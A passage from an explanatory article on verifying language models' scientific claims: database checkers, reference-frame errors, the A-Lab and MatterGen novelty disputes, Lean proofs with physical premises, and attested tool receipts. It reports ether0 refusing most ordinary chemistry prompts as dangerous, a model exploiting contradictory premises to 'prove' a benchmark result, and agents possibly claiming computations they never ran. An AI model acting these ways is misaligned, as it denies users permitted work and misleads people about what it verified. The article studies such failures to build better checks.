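| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |

Nearly all the gain came from DeepSeek and Qwen, because the other two models already made few mistakes. On the half-lives of 63 isotopes, the same method raised overall accuracy from 81% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 88% to 99% and GPT-5.5 from 82% to 93%, though Polat and colleagues consider these two gains only suggestive.

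The 4% excludes the answers, about a fifth of the total, in which the software couldn't find a readable formula. If those count as failures, the failure rate fell from just under 40% to 25%. Giving the models the right facts before they answered did worse by this measure, with 43% failures, mostly because the models then answered in prose that the software couldn't parse. About two-thirds of the answers without a readable formula contained the correct formula somewhere in the text.

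### Why detection matters more than repair

Polat and colleagues derive an equation for the error rate after correction. It uses five quantities:

- $e_0$ is the share of claims that are wrong before correction.
- $r_d$ is the detection rate, the chance that a wrong claim triggers a correction.
- $r_p$ is the repair rate, the chance that a wrong claim becomes right once the model has the reference value.
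- $\phi$ is the false-alarm rate, the chance that a correct claim triggers a correction.
- $\rho$ is the chance that rewriting after a false alarm makes a correct claim wrong.

A wrong claim becomes right only if the checker detects it and the model repairs it, which has probability $r_d r_p$. It therefore stays wrong with probability $1 - r_d r_p$. A correct claim becomes wrong only if there is a false alarm and the rewriting spoils it, which has probability $\phi\rho$. Wrong claims make up a share $e_0$ of the total and correct ones $1 - e_0$, so the new error rate is

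$$e_1 = \underbrace{e_0(1 - r_d r_p)}_{\text{wrong and still wrong}} + \underbrace{(1 - e_0)\,\phi\rho}_{\text{correct but spoiled}}.$$

For molecular formulas, $e_0 = 0.22$, $r_d = 0.82$ and $r_p = 0.97$. With no false alarms, this gives

$$e_1 = 0.22 \times (1 - 0.82 \times 0.97) = 0.045,$$

or 4.5%, close to the measured 4%. The equation is bookkeeping, so the match shows only that the measurements are roughly consistent with one another.

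In a test on stored answers, only 51% of the formulas the checker flagged were wrong. The false alarms did little harm because the models seldom broke a correct formula when they rewrote it. Across 444 prompt-model pairs, correction fixed 86 formulas and broke six.

The equation also shows that better detection would reduce errors more than better repair. Perfect repair would lower the formula error rate only from 4.5% to 4.0%, while detecting every error would lower it to 0.7%. The difference is larger for formation energies, which measure the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The models got these wrong 31% of the time, and the checker detected only 19% of the errors. Perfect repair would still leave about 25% wrong, while perfect detection would leave about 6%, even if only 80% of repairs succeeded. The measured error rate after repair was 24%, slightly lower than the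 equation allows, presumably because the rates come from slightly different sets of answers.

Detection fails mainly because the software can't extract the claim. It may miss a number without a unit, or a short final answer that doesn't name the substance. Qwen3-235B gave the wrong formation energy 59% of the time, and the checker caught none of its 57 errors during generation. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model tested separately, got half of its formulas wrong, and the checker corrected almost none of them. Haiku wrote the numbers in its formulas as Unicode subscripts (such as ₂), which the software didn't recognise as digits. Converting them would be easy, but Polat and colleagues had finalised the software in advance so that they couldn't tune it to the results.

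Another detector needed no database. It had the model answer eight times and flagged a value if the answers disagreed. As a second stage, it raised detection of formation-energy errors from 19% to about 94% where the software could read the values, but accuracy did not improve. For Claude Sonnet 5, it also flagged 94% of the correct values. It provided no reference value, so a model that rewrote its answer often replaced one wrong number with another. Only 46% of the rewritten answers were correct.

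Self-critique without outside data did not help either. It hardly changed the error rate for formulas and raised the rate for formation energies from 31% to 38%, correcting 35 wrong answers but making 55 right ones wrong. A more elaborate method, in which the model writes questions about its own claims, answers them separately and then revises, was also not enough. More reasoning won't supply a fact the model never learned, such as the formula of a rare drug.

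Extra attempts can help when the model has a rough idea of the answer. Generating eight answers and selecting one left 21% of formation energies wrong, compared with 24% for the database method. But it took about eight times as much generation as a single answer, compared with 1.75 times for the database method.

An answer can state correct facts and still reach a wrong conclusion. Polat and colleagues set 52 tasks, such as calculating a molar mass, whose answers depended on a formula or a formation energy. Accuracy was 80% with a checker that verified only these facts and 83% without it, not a significant difference. An audit of 205 flags from the checker found that 203 concerned claims with no bearing on the final answer.

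Accuracy rose to 90% when the software also calculated the final quantity from the verified facts. For ampicillin, it would add up the atomic masses to get 349.4 grams per mole and reject 365.4, the value for amoxicillin. But software that can do this has solved the problem, so the improvement shows little about questions for which nobody has written the calculation.

### When a correct answer disagrees with the reference

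A correct number can differ from the database value because the two describe different conditions or come from different methods. Polat and colleagues call this a difference in reference frame. Their clearest example is the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material. For gallium nitride, used in blue LEDs, measurements give about 3.4 electronvolts, while a common approximate calculation gives about 1.7.

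The checker took its band gaps from the Materials Project, a database of calculated properties, while the models usually gave measured ones. Of the 116 band gaps it flagged as errors, 107 were correct experimental values. Repairing those values would have replaced good measurements with poor estimates.

Polat and colleagues changed the rule so that a value $v$ passes if it is close enough to the reference value $v_r$ in at least one documented frame $r$:

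$$|v - v_r| \le \tau \quad \text{for some } r.$$

Here $\tau$ is the tolerance. The measured error rate for band gaps then fell from 34.6% to zero. This is fairer to the models, but it weakens the check. An engineer designing an LED needs the measured gap, but a model that gave the calculated one would pass. It would be safer to put the frame in the question and require the answer to use it.

The choice of frame mattered less for formation energies. Values calculated at absolute zero differed from values measured at room temperature by only 0.11 electronvolts per atom on average, and the tolerance was 0.15 or 25%. Accepting either frame changed only nine answers from wrong to correct, so most of the errors did not come from the choice of frame.

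A similar problem arose with the Sackur–Tetrode constant, which appears in formulas for the entropy of a gas and depends on pressure. It is about $-1.1517$ at the modern standard pressure of 100 kilopascals and $-1.1649$ at the older standard of 101.325 kilopascals. The reference list had the older value, so the checker marked the modern one wrong. Correcting this entry eliminated all five cases in which the checker had made Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5 worse on physical constants.

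A lookup can also find the wrong form of a substance. Titanium dioxide has several crystal forms, including rutile. When Polat and colleagues tried a simpler lookup by chemical composition, it returned the form with the lowest calculated energy, which has a different symmetry from rutile. That lookup found entries for only 27 of 127 crystals but for all 141 molecules, whose names are usually unambiguous.

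A checker's mistakes in reading numbers can look like scientific errors in the answer. In the first test on physical constants, the checker seemed to raise accuracy from 84% to 99%. Polat and colleagues traced about 23 of the roughly 29 supposed errors to their own software. It had read $1.602176634 \times 10^{-19}$, the charge of an electron in coulombs, without the exponent. When the models restated it in plainer notation, the software counted this as a correction. After they fixed the software, accuracy was 95.0% without the checker and 95.7% with it.

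### Different forms of the same answer

Chemists often write molecules in SMILES, a notation that describes atoms and bonds in a line of text. Ethanol can be written as `CCO` or `OCC`, depending on which end you start from. RDKit, a widely used chemistry toolkit, converts both to the same standard form, so a program can compare them exactly. Dimethyl ether, `COC`, has the same formula as ethanol, $\mathrm{C_2H_6O}$, but RDKit gives it a different standard form, so the two don't match.

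No routine exists for deciding in general whether two scientific answers are equivalent. For example, $\tfrac12 mv^2$ and $p^2/2m$ are the same kinetic energy only if $p$ stands for momentum, and a checker may need the question to determine that.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, trained models to decide whether a response matches a reference answer. They also built a benchmark, SCI-VerifyBench, with 500 cases in each of five areas: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science. Each case has a question, a reference answer and a response to check. In each area, 350 responses are real model outputs and 150 are answers rewritten into forms meant to be equivalent. The researchers favoured cases on which five models disagreed, and kept only those on which human experts agreed.

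| Checker | All areas | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B, an earlier specialist | 78.0% | 67.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 74.6% | 88.0% |
| SCI-Verifier, 4 billion parameters | 85.4% | 77.4% | 83.2% |
| SCI-Verifier, 8 billion parameters | 86.3% | 79.6% | 80.6% |

The larger SCI-Verifier got 34 more of the 2,500 cases right than GPT-5. It had an advantage because its 14,000 training examples came from the same process as the test. In chemistry it did worse than both GPT-5 and its smaller version. Physics was the hardest area for almost every model tested.

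An error rate of 14% on deliberately difficult cases is probably higher than a user would see in ordinary work. But the scores count both accepted wrong answers and rejected correct answers as errors, so they don't measure soundness. SCI-Verifier also needs a reference answer, so it can be used to mark a benchmark or train a model, but not to check the answer to an open question.

### What a program can confirm about a proposed molecule

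If a chemist asks for a molecule that nobody has made, no database entry can confirm the answer. A program can still count the atoms to confirm the formula and count the bonds on each atom to check its valence (the number of bonds it can form).

Even a formula without a structure can fail a test. In an ordinary neutral molecule of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and sulfur, with their most common valences, the number of rings plus double bonds is

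$$\frac{2C + 2 + N - H}{2},$$

where the letters are the numbers of carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen atoms. For ampicillin this is $(32 + 2 + 3 - 19)/2 = 9$, which matches its three rings and six double bonds. With one more hydrogen atom, the result would be 8.5, which is impossible. The test can't distinguish ampicillin from amoxicillin, because oxygen doesn't appear in the formula.

*Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) uses checks like these to train a model. Its examples include validity, a similarity of at least 0.6 to a given molecule, and a QED score of at least 0.9. QED measures how closely a molecule's basic properties resemble those of existing drugs. A program can calculate the score exactly, but a high score doesn't show that the molecule treats any disease.

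In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained ether0, a model with 24 billion parameters, on 640,730 chemistry problems, using three kinds of checker.

Code alone checked about 433,000 of the problems. Some could be answered with any molecule that had a given formula. For others, code compared the answer with a known one but did not always require an exact match. When ether0 had to identify a molecule found in an organism, the checker accepted any molecule whose similarity to the right one was at least 0.7, so it could accept the wrong molecule.

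Another 183,000 problems relied partly on trained models. One predicted solubility. Another, the Molecular Transformer, predicted whether a proposed reaction would produce the requested molecule, while a catalogue lookup confirmed that the ingredients were for sale. In a separate test by Narayanan and colleagues, the Molecular Transformer predicted the correct product for only 64.1% of reactions, and ether0 scored 70%. A synthesis that passes the Molecular Transformer's check is therefore worth trying but may not work.

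No checker was accurate enough to judge properties such as smell or toxicity in a new molecule, so Narayanan and colleagues instead wrote roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers came from laboratory measurements. This method is reliable, but it only covers molecules that someone has already measured.

A molecule can satisfy the formula and valence rules and still be chemically absurd. For several tasks, the checker also split each molecule into its rings and small groups of neighbouring atoms, and required every piece to have appeared in a known molecule. This test rejects any molecule with a new kind of ring, even one that chemists could make, and it can accept an impossible molecule made of familiar pieces. During training, ether0 still produced undesirable structures in some tasks, so the researchers filtered these out and later added a reward for better ones.

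The checks also can't help when a model gives no answer. *MolRGen* (2026) tested ether0 on 1,000 new prompts and found that it refused 983 of them at least once, usually because it treated an ordinary request as dangerous. About 11% of its attempts to generate molecules were refusals.

### Whether a predicted material exists and is new

For many inorganic materials, a program can check whether the charges in a formula balance. In $\mathrm{Mg_3NiO_4}$, each magnesium and nickel ion has a charge of $+2$ and each oxygen ion $-2$, so the total is $3 \cdot 2 + 2 - 4 \cdot 2 = 0$. This makes the formula plausible, but it doesn't show whether the compound forms or how its atoms are arranged.

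Simulation can estimate whether a material is stable. The usual test is to look for a mixture of other compounds that has the same overall composition but lower energy. Finding one such mixture shows that the material is unstable, provided that the calculated energies are right. A prediction of stability requires more evidence, because a single competing compound that is missing from the database or has the wrong calculated energy could reverse the result.

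The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tested such predictions by trying to make the materials. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Models trained on published experiments propose recipes, and robots mix and heat the powders. The lab then fires X-rays at the product and records the angles at which they scatter. Software compares this diffraction pattern with the one expected for the target, and the lab counts the attempt as a success if the target seems to make up more than half of the sample.

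The A-Lab paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. According to Chemistry World, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed out "very serious problems" on social media. Leslie Schoop of Princeton then proposed a fuller analysis. The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had found no new materials.

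Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 cases that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes:

| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| The expected pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
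| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The disagreement about order is over whether magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions in the crystal, as in the predicted form of $\mathrm{Mg_3NiO_4}$, or share the same positions at random, as in the long-known mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The ordered form should produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21 degrees, which the A-Lab's sample lacked.

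The spacing of the atoms also suggests a mixture. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide. A random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom should be close to the weighted average:

$$\tfrac34 \times 4.214 + \tfrac14 \times 4.1718 = 4.2035.$$

The A-Lab's structure file gives 4.2031. The sample probably had the intended composition, but in a form that chemists had studied for years.

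For some targets, X-ray diffraction can't reliably distinguish a new material from a known one. Tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays almost equally because they have 50 and 51 electrons, so one lead compound containing both has nearly the same pattern whether they are ordered or mixed. The mixed version is a known relative of the pigment Naples yellow. A good fit to the ordered structure is no evidence of a new material if the known one would fit as well. Leeman and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who claims a new material must test whether known compounds, including leftover ingredients, explain the data. They had to reconstruct the A-Lab's measurements from published graphs, and they don't present their own fits as definitive.

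Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later published an *Author Correction*, explaining that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, and those 36 are not the same set that Leeman and colleagues examined.

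The correction doesn't resolve every disagreement. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, which is reasonable when testing whether the lab can make what it sets out to make. Such a result is much weaker evidence that the lab can discover materials. The old claim that the A-Lab made "41 novel compounds" also still appears in a short summary on the PubMed Central copy of the corrected paper, so a citation checker that only searched for the quotation would accept it.

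The A-Lab's failures are hard to interpret too. Only 30% of its 353 recipes produced their target, and two of the 17 targets it never obtained formed after people reground the samples and heated them further. Failure with a few recipes is therefore weak evidence that a material can't exist. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the stability calculation was wrong for three other targets. Attempts to make one lanthanum compound kept producing a different one, which chemists make routinely even though the calculations classed it as highly unstable.

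A similar dispute arose over MatterGen, Microsoft's model for generating materials. Its developers reported making a new oxide with two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the sample belongs to a known series of tantalum-chromium oxides. A version with equal numbers of the two metals dates from 1971 and was in the reference data that the developers used to check for novelty. The automated check missed the match because the known compound is disordered and the prediction was ordered. The two descriptions also use different orientations, and rotating one by 90 degrees makes the structures nearly identical.

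Juelsholt refitted the published diffraction data and found about 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, closer to the known compound than to the prediction. He cautions that this composition may also be wrong, because the developers didn't describe their instrument in enough detail. The original fit also set the vibration of every atom to exactly zero, which is physically impossible. A program could have caught this more basic error without a database or another experiment.

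## Proofs that rest on measurements and assumptions

Juelsholt's estimate of how much tantalum and chromium the MatterGen sample contained depends on assumptions about an instrument whose details he didn't have. A proof assistant can check reasoning from such assumptions but can't confirm that they're true.

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) give a small example in Lean in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*. They define a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. They define its kinetic energy as $\tfrac12 mv^2$ and prove that this is never negative. The theorem holds for anything that fits these definitions, but it doesn't show that they fit an electron in an accelerator. Near the speed of light, $\tfrac12 mv^2$ gives the wrong energy.

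Krippendorf and colleagues leave it to scientists to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended physics and whether its assumptions suit the system under study. Formalisation in Lean is still valuable, and it exposed an error in a widely cited 2006 paper on a model with extra Higgs bosons. The paper's condition for stability missed some edge cases.

A Lean proof can also be correct and have no physical content. Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *AxQM*, take the exercise of showing that a particle with constant acceleration $a$, starting from rest, travels a distance quadratic in time. A careless formalisation defines the distance as $\tfrac12 at^2$ and then proves that it equals $\tfrac12 at^2$. A faithful one starts with an unknown position $x(t)$ that satisfies

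$$x''(t) = a, \qquad x(0) = 0, \qquad x'(0) = 0,$$

and derives $x(t) = \tfrac12 at^2$. Lean accepts both.

The axiom list that Lean prints for a theorem doesn't include physical premises. *Thermodynamic Limits of Proof* (2026) reports a scan of 121 Lean results that found only the standard axioms, although the paper's argument relies on special relativity and calibrated detectors. Those premises enter as hypotheses or cited inputs, and a hypothesis is part of the theorem ("if the detector is calibrated, then ..."), so Lean doesn't list it as an axiom. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026) makes its premises easier to find by giving physical postulates a different name from mathematical axioms.

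### Deducing a prediction and inferring a theory

Suppose a cup of coffee at 90°C stands in a room at 20°C and cools at a rate proportional to the difference between the two temperatures:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - 20), \qquad \text{so} \qquad T(t) = 20 + 70e^{-kt}.$$

It reaches 60°C when $e^{-kt} = 40/70$, which gives $t = \ln(7/4)/k$. This is a deduction, and Lean can check every step.

Suppose someone measures the coffee and finds that it takes 22 minutes to reach 60°C. This doesn't prove the cooling law, because coffee that lost heat at a steady rate could also reach 60°C after 22 minutes. More readings would rule out the steady rate, but some other curve would always pass through all of them.

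Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, point out that much of science works in this second direction. Scientists derive predictions from competing theories and keep the theory that predicts best. No amount of data turns that choice into a theorem unless someone adds assumptions, usually a probability model. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a theory $H$ after data $D$:

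$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(D \mid H')\,P(H')}.$$

Lean can confirm the calculation. The prior $P(H)$, the likelihood $P(D \mid H)$ and the list of theories in the sum are all premises.

### A model proposes the assumptions and a scientist reviews them

Medvedev and colleagues built a system around this division of labour:

1. A researcher asks a question in ordinary language.
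2. An AI agent proposes a mathematical model and separates the information it received from the assumptions it added. It can search the literature or ask for more data.
3. The agent writes a Lean proof of its answer and revises it until Lean accepts.
4. A scientist reads the assumptions and the conclusion, as Lean code, and approves or rejects them.
5. After a rejection, the agent revises its work to address the scientist's comments.

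One test question concerns a box of 50 balls, each black or white. Someone draws ten balls, all black, and doesn't put them back. In boxes of this kind, the share of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. What is the probability that the next ball is black?

A short informal answer would apply Bayes' rule and give a number. But a mean and a standard deviation don't determine the prior, which is the probability of each possible number of black balls before the draws. Both agents chose a beta-binomial prior, a standard distribution for counts with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. For a box of 50 balls, the mean and standard deviation require

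$$\frac{a}{a+b} = 0.75, \qquad 0.75 \cdot 0.25 \cdot \frac{a+b+50}{50\,(a+b+1)} = 0.1^2,$$

which gives $a = 21.3$ and $b = 7.1$. With this prior, each black ball drawn adds 1 to $a$, so the answer is

$$\frac{21.3 + 10}{28.4 + 10} = \frac{313}{384} \approx 0.815.$$

A different prior can give a very different answer. Suppose that of every 168 boxes, 23 contain only black balls, 70 contain 35 black balls and 75 contain 36. The mean is still 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.1, but ten black balls in a row are now strong evidence of an all-black box, and the probability that the next ball is black is about 0.96. Lean would accept a proof of either answer from the prior that produced it. The agents' agreement on 313/384 shows that the beta-binomial is a conventional choice, but it isn't evidence of how anyone filled the boxes.

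An informal derivation can also leave out whether drawn items are put back. If a box starts with 50 balls, 40 of them black, and ten black balls are drawn, the probability that the next ball is black is 30/40 if the drawn balls stay out and 40/50 if each goes back after its draw.

### What the four tasks show

Medvedev and colleagues gave two agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, four tasks each and counted all eight answers as correct:

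| Task | Agent | Answer | Lines of proof | Lines a person checked | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next ball from the box | Claude | 313/384 | 363 | 23 | 2 |
| | GPT | 313/384 | 289 | 24 | 2 |
| Number of fish in a lake | Claude | mean about 5,900 in its central scenario | 428 | 97 | 6 |
| | GPT | mean about 3,400 | 207 | 39 | 2 |
| When to salt heating water | Claude | at once | 329 | 41 | 5 |
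| | GPT | at once | 273 | 27 | 5 |
| Time for coffee to cool to 60°C | Claude | 18 to 35 minutes | 115 | 25 | 1 |
| | GPT | 30 to 32 minutes | 273 | 16 | 4 |

The reviewer had to check 292 of the 2,277 lines, or about 13%. That probably understates the work, because the eight runs took 27 rounds of review and the reviewer may have reread much of the text each time.

"Correct" also means less for some tasks than for others. For the lake, the expected answer was a set of probability distributions, with no target number, and the agents' average estimates differed by more than 70%. GPT calculated its decimal figures with ordinary computer arithmetic, which Lean had not certified. For the coffee, Claude's best estimate was about 22 minutes, well below GPT's range. Claude assumed that the cup stores no heat, while GPT included the heat stored in the mug. Each result follows from its own assumptions.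 If Claude had halved its assumed rate of heat transfer, its estimate would have doubled and the proof would still have worked.

These runs show that current agents can turn simple scientific questions into checked proofs with a short list of premises. Medvedev and colleagues suggest that the approach could change research across all sciences, but four simple tasks are weak evidence for that. They didn't compare the system with the same agents working without Lean, so the runs don't show that it reduces errors or saves a scientist time. They also didn't plant a plausible but false assumption to see whether the reviewer would notice, which seems the most useful experiment to do next. The paper mentions judging whether a measured spectrum is consistent with a calculated one. A task like that, with real instruments and disputed conventions, would be a much harder test than the task about a cup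 of coffee.

### Premises that must come from a tool

A scientist may approve the cooling law and still reason from a number that the model made up. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes a system, EG-VAR, that prevents this by accepting data only from tools. The tests used tabular data.

Suppose someone asks which crater in a table has the largest diameter. A tool finds the row with the largest value and returns its contents, with an attestation that records the query, the source and the result. The proof also needs a rule connecting cells in the table to claims about the world, which Ren calls a lift. Here the lift is that the "name" column identifies the crater. The model combines the attested cells and the lift into a proof, and Lean checks it. The model can't create attestations or add axioms, so it can't introduce a number of its own. If it finds no valid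 proof, EG-VAR abstains.

EG-VAR correctly answered all 120 questions about tables, while the same model with the same tools but no proofs correctly answered 114. EG-VAR had an advantage because each question came with a formal statement prepared in advance. For example, one question asked "which time" had the lowest earthquake magnitude. The prepared statement specified a date, but the other system gave a time of day and lost the point.

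When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the formal statements itself, EG-VAR matched the expected answer on 101 of the 120 questions. Four of its verified answers (3.3% of all questions) were correct proofs of the wrong statement. In one, the question asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies, and the model left out "top five". Ren gives a 1.7% rate of such errors for the stronger Claude Opus, but tested Opus only on nine questions that Sonnet had failed, so this figure seems to be based on the assumption that Opus would do as well as Sonnet on the rest.

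Ren also altered some tables to contradict what the models had learned in training. In one, Egypt's population was 12 people and Yemen's was about 25 million. Sonnet looked up both numbers and still answered that Egypt was larger all three times, even when the question began "According to the table below". EG-VAR answered Yemen every time, with a verified proof.

Yemen is the correct answer according to the table, but it is wrong in reality. The attestation shows that the number 12 came from that cell but can't show that the number is correct, and EG-VAR's guarantee explicitly excludes corrupted data that passes its basic checks. Attested instrument readings have the same limit. A thermometer that reads two degrees high gives a genuine but wrong reading of 62°C for coffee at 60°C, and averaging a hundred readings reduces the random error but not the two-degree error. Attestation does make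 the error easier to trace, because an auditor knows which thermometer to test.

The lifts also need to be right, because EG-VAR can verify a false claim from accurate data if a lift treats the wrong column as the name. The table of countries alone had 63 lifts. One model drafted the lifts, another reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults but did not edit individual entries, so people did much less of the auditing than in Medvedev and colleagues' system.

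A second check on the values can also reject correct ones. *PRIME* (2026), which also ties an agent's conclusions to attested evidence, tested a check that rejected 19 wrong values and 46 right ones. It prevented eight of 11 unsupported conclusions but weakened the final conclusion on 43 tasks. After a rejection, PRIME gives the strongest conclusion that the remaining evidence allows, whereas EG-VAR abstains when it can't prove a claim. PRIME's approach is more useful to a reader who can act on a partial answer.

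### Recovering premises that nobody wrote down

Most written arguments leave out some premises. "The forecast is rain, so take an umbrella" depends on the unstated rule that people should take an umbrella when the forecast is rain. Logicians call such an argument an enthymeme. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) defines it as an argument whose stated premises $P$ don't entail its conclusion $c$. Reconstructing the argument means finding extra premises $\Delta$ so that $P$ and $\Delta$ together entail $c$.

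Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, have a language model propose $\Delta$ in one step or six. Software translates every sentence into logic, and a SAT solver then tests whether

$$P \land \Delta \land \neg c$$

is unsatisfiable. If it is, the conclusion follows.

The translation is less rigorous than the solver. Because two writers rarely use the same words, the software treats phrases as identical if a language model scores them as similar enough. In one example, it treats "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" as the same statement. Walking implies moving, but a tiger can also move by swimming. The solver's result therefore depends on an unproven similarity judgment.

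Even with a perfect translation, this test would be easy to pass, because adding the premise "if $P$, then $c$" makes any argument valid, including "the moon is full, so the coffee will be cold by noon". Feng and Hunter also tell the model in advance whether the premise supports or contradicts the claim, so the model has to supply a link even if no sensible one exists. Someone still has to decide whether the added premise is true.

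Another test is to remove a premise and see whether the conclusion still follows. Ben-Naim, David and Hunter (2026), in *Elucidating Arguments Maps in Propositional Logic*, note that adding the implicit premises can make some of the stated ones redundant. Medvedev and colleagues cite work by Quan, Gubelmann and Freitas that tests whether a proof really needs the premise it claims to use. If the proof about the box still worked without the premise that all ten balls were black, its conclusion wouldn't depend on the observation. In simple logic, a solver can settle whether a premise is needed. In Lean, if a proof fails without a premise, we learn only that this proof needed it, because another proof might not.

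Contradictory premises are worse than redundant ones, because any conclusion can be proved from them. If the premises are that a box held 50 balls, ten came out and 45 remain, Lean will accept a proof that the next ball is black and another that it is white. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check for this, in which software replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the usual reason is a contradiction in the premises. A theorem about the zeros of certain functions used in optics prompted this check. Two premises in its formal statement contradicted each other, although a translation of the statement back into ordinary mathematics had looked faithful.

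One small mistake can create a contradiction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a competition problem about a repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is $N$. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period but did not exclude zero. Shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so no sequence satisfied the premises, and a model used the contradiction to "prove" the result. The placeholder test can detect such a proof, but it can't detect premises that are false yet consistent, such as a population of 12 for Egypt.

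### Who can approve a premise

Some premises look harmless in Lean because the code omits details a specialist would ask about. In the kinetic-energy example of Krippendorf and colleagues, mass and velocity are plain numbers without units. A car of 1,000 kilograms at 20 metres per second has a kinetic energy of 200,000 joules. If someone enters the speed in kilometres per hour, as 72, the result is about 13 times too large, but the theorem that kinetic energy isn't negative still holds. Other conventions are harder to write down. Medvedev and colleagues point out that in a gym 40 plus 40 can make 100, because the weight of the bar counts too.

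Sampling assumptions can matter more than the data. Estimating a fish population without catching any fish requires an assumption about what share the observers detect. If they count 1,000, the population is about 3,300 at a detection rate of 30% and 5,000 at a rate of 20%. In Claude's analysis of the lake, the mean was about 2,800 with high detectability and about 17,000 with low. Both agents also assumed that their lists of eight kinds of fish were complete. An ecologist could judge these assumptions, but a mathematician might not be able to, even with perfect knowledge of Lean.

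Claude's proof places the mean for its central scenario between 5,870 and 5,880. That interval bounds the calculation error, given the model. A reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty about the fish, which is far larger.

EG-VAR labels uncertain evidence as verified, supported, plausible or speculative. A conclusion can't have a higher label than its weakest premise. This prevents a conclusion that rests on a guess from being labeled verified, but it doesn't account for how uncertainty accumulates across premises. If a conclusion needs ten independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

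A reviewer must also check whether a premise contains most of the conclusion. Yin and colleagues found such a case in a published benchmark, where one task asked for a proof that a quantum algorithm produces a certain output from a combination of two states. The formal version took the algorithm's effect on each state as a premise and never described the algorithm, so only a trivial step remained. Deciding what an argument may assume takes knowledge of the field. Most physicists would accept the cooling law as a premise in the coffee problem, but nobody should accept "the coffee takes 22 minutes".

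Other projects also involve people at this stage. People chose what to formalise and how to state it for the library behind *CausalSmith* (2026), a system for research on cause and effect. A person then reviewed the Lean statements that agents had drafted. *EconCSLib* (2026), which formalises research in economics and computation, includes an interface for human validation.

Medvedev and colleagues conclude that reviewers will need both a sound understanding of the world and fluency in Lean or a similar language. Few ecologists can read Lean. Translating the premises into English would let more specialists take part, but the translation would also have to be correct. The theorem about zeros shows that a translation can look faithful and still hide a contradiction. Splitting the review between an ecologist and a Lean expert might work better, if they discuss each premise together.

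The paper also proposes databases of expert-certified assumptions. These would save reviewers from judging the same premise repeatedly, but each entry would need to include the conditions under which it holds. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) explains that an objection about test conditions can defeat an argument from data, and answering the objection can restore it. For example, a certified rate of heat loss for a cup in still air would need a new review if the cup stood by an open window.

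## Records of tests and computations

Many answers from AI agents depend on a test or computation having been run. Anyone who relies on an agent's claim that all the tests pass, or that its new method is 91% accurate, trusts that the run took place and gave that result. A certified rate of heat loss depends on an experiment in the same way.

Suppose the request is for the pH of a litre of pure water after adding 0.001 moles of sulfuric acid. Each molecule gives up one or two hydrogen ions, so a chemist can work out by hand that the pH is between about 2.7 and 3. Choosing between 2.750 and 2.751 takes a simulation, and an agent can offer several kinds of evidence that it ran one:

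| Evidence | What it establishes | What the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the simulation ran | Nothing | The agent |
| A log of commands and outputs | These commands ran and printed this output | Whoever recorded the log |
| The code, input data and results | What the program does, for anyone who reads it | That these results came from this code |
| An independent rerun | This code and data give this result | The code, the data and the person who reran it |
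| A cryptographic proof | A stated program gives this output on a stated input | The program, the input and the cryptography |

A log is good evidence only if the agent couldn't have written it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary software runs each tool for the model and signs a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, and hashes (short fingerprints) of the input and output. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. But the same key makes and checks the signatures, so an outsider who could check a receipt could also forge one. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) avoids this with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the key's owner can make. It also adds each receipt to an append-only log and provides no way to sign the model's own prose.

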